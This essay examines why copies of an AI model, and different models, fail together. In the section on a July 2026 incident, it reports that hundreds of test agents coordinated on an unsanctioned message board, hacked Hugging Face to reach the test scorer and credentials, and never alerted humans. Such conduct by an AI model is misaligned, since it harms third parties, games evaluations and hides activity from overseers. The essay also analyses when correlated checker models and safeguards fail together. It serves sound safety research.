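| Independently | 63% | usually one or two |
| In groups of 1,000 | 0.1% | usually 1,000 |
| All together | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |

After ten years, the company with independent copies would have seen about 3,650 failures and would know its failure rate well. The company whose copies share a flaw would have a 99.6% chance of having seen none. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence against a common-cause failure.

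Which company is in more danger depends on how many failures people can survive. If they can absorb single failures but not a million at once, the shared flaw is far worse. But on most days at least one of the independent copies fails, so a pessimist who thinks a single failure could do irreversible harm should, on these numbers, strongly prefer identical copies.

### A faulty gene in nearly every cell

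Li-Fraumeni syndrome is a biological example of a shared flaw. Nearly every cell of an affected person has one working copy of the gene TP53 and one altered copy. St. Jude's *Li-Fraumeni syndrome* (2016) explains that cancer can follow when a cell's working copy is damaged.

The medical reference GeneReviews' *Li-Fraumeni Syndrome* gives lifetime risks for the classic form of the condition, and risks by age 50 from an international study of 4,028 people:

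| | Americans in general | People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Women, by age 50 | 6.0% | 92.4% |
| Men, by age 50 | 3.4% | 59.7% |
| Women, lifetime | 38.7% | 90% |
| Men, lifetime | 39.2% | 70% |

(The figure for women by 50 is higher than the lifetime figure because the two come from different studies.) The percentages understate the difference, since no risk can exceed 100%. By the compounding formula, women with the syndrome average about 42 times as many malignancies by age 50 as other women, and men with it average about 26 times as many as other men.

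The highest estimates probably exaggerate the risk for a typical carrier. According to MyPathologyReport's *Li-Fraumeni syndrome (TP53)*, they come from families that researchers studied because so many members had cancer. For carriers found in other ways, the article puts the risk closer to 80% by age 70, and lower still for some variants of the gene.

Even so, the cells don't all turn cancerous at once, because each one still has to lose its working copy of TP53 separately. Up to half of people with the syndrome develop a second cancer, typically about ten years after the first. The cells share a weakness, but no single event triggers cancer in all of them. AI systems could share both a weakness and a trigger, for instance if a piece of news or a software update reached every copy on the same day.

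The syndrome also shows that an average can hide large differences in risk. Cancer is close to certain for some people with a harmful TP53 variant, but only between one person in 3,000 and one in 10,000 carries such a variant. Carriers' extra cancers therefore raise the average for the whole population by only about a tenth of one per cent, so nobody could infer their risk from the figure of one in 20 quadrillion.

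### The July 2026 attack

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and often receive the same instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that running more copies produces more work without making the outputs independent, and that systems that share a model, data or infrastructure may have the same vulnerabilities.

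The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of many agents failing together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. The independent evaluator METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

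That is a small share of all the agents. If there were 20,000, for example, 3.5% took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. If each of those 533 had decided independently, with a 3.5% chance of joining, only about 19 would have joined.

METR used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It did not check the results in detail, and an agent could have several motives:

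| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program scoring the test | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An oversight in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, so those agents had the same reason to look for a way to cheat.

We can't tell from the figures how much of this came from a shared disposition and how much from agents influencing one another. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, which suggests that influence could explain a good deal. Most of the activity came from one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates in his summary of the investigation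 that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one model. The weights did not make it inevitable either, since METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using one AI to check another works poorly when both are copies of the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another. When the agents were copies of one model, both failed in 90% of the trials where at least one failed. If two agents each failed independently a tenth of the time, the figure would be about 5%. Some of the overlap may come from the first agent passing on its errors, but the overlap shrank when the second agent used a different model. Choosing that model from a different company brought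 no further improvement.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that trend continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but they will have a larger proportion of those errors in common.

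Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent models would have been expected to share fewer than one such error. These were questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where people often disagree, and "wrong" meant differing from the majority of 100 people. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, among three models forecasting real events. By Kohli's formula, those three are worth about 1.2 votes.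 The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

Pairwise correlations can also miss the most important case, in which every model fails. Suppose three models answer four questions:

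| | First set of models | Second set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | all three wrong | none wrong |
| Question 2 | only A wrong | B and C wrong |
| Question 3 | only B wrong | A and C wrong |
| Question 4 | only C wrong | A and B wrong |

In both sets, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as expected if their errors were independent. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first set and on none in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and gives a real example. In one mathematics test, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

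For safeguards, even a moderate correlation can be ruinous. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers make the same error. When both have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim, partly because each model made many errors. Correlation matters much more when errors are rare. Two independent safeguards that each fail in one task out of 46,000 would fail together about once in 2 billion tasks, but with a correlation of 0.26 they would do so about once in 177,000. The correlation between such reliable safeguards could be quite different from 0.26, but it would have to be extremely small for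 multiplying their failure rates to give the right rate of joint failure.

Using different models also can't help when the specification is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that mixing models makes failures more independent only for faults that the specification covers. If the specification leaves out something important, every model that follows it can make the same mistake.

Some evidence suggests that copies of a single model fail more independently on long tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on the same questions and separated the errors that recurred across runs from those that varied randomly. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The July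 attack is a strong counterexample, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same unwanted goal for days. Random errors may be more typical when agents can't communicate.

### One correction for every copy

Optimists rightly point out that shared weights also make failures easier to fix, because a developer can retrain a model once and replace every copy. Doctors can't replace the faulty gene in every cell of a person with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, so they watch for tumors, for example with a yearly whole-body scan.

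A flaw that every copy shares can also be easier to find. Suppose one copy in a million has a flaw that any test would reveal. Testers who examine 1,000 copies have a 0.1% chance of finding a faulty one. If all the copies have the flaw, testing one is enough. But this advantage disappears if the flaw appears in only one task in a million. A thousand tests then have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, even though every copy has it.

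The July attack shows that a failure shared by many agents can be large and still go unnoticed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing. METR found only a handful of cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. Agents with the same flaw may not reliably report one another.

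A correction also has to fix the cause of a failure. OpenAI wiped a previous message board on 6 July while dealing with an earlier security problem, but newly launched agents were communicating again by 8 July. The wipe had not changed the models. Retraining might have worked better, but a bad update reaches every copy as quickly as a good one. Developers also can't replace copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

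### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how widely failures are shared by giving many isolated copies of a model the same task and counting how many do something harmful. Repeating the experiment with copies that can communicate would help separate a shared flaw from the influence of other agents, and repeating it with different models would show how much using a variety of models reduces shared failures. Most existing studies count wrong answers, which may cluster differently from harmful actions. Researchers also need to measure how often all the safeguards fail on the same task.

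How far a correction reaches depends partly on its speed. In July, hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face less than three days after the first message on the main board. Developers would need to show that they can detect a shared failure and stop every copy faster than that. They would also need to test retrained models in situations that the retraining did not cover. If the flaw does not reappear in those situations or in later versions, the optimists' reply is strong. If the copies still fail together when the trigger changes, the correction has reached every copy without removing the flaw.
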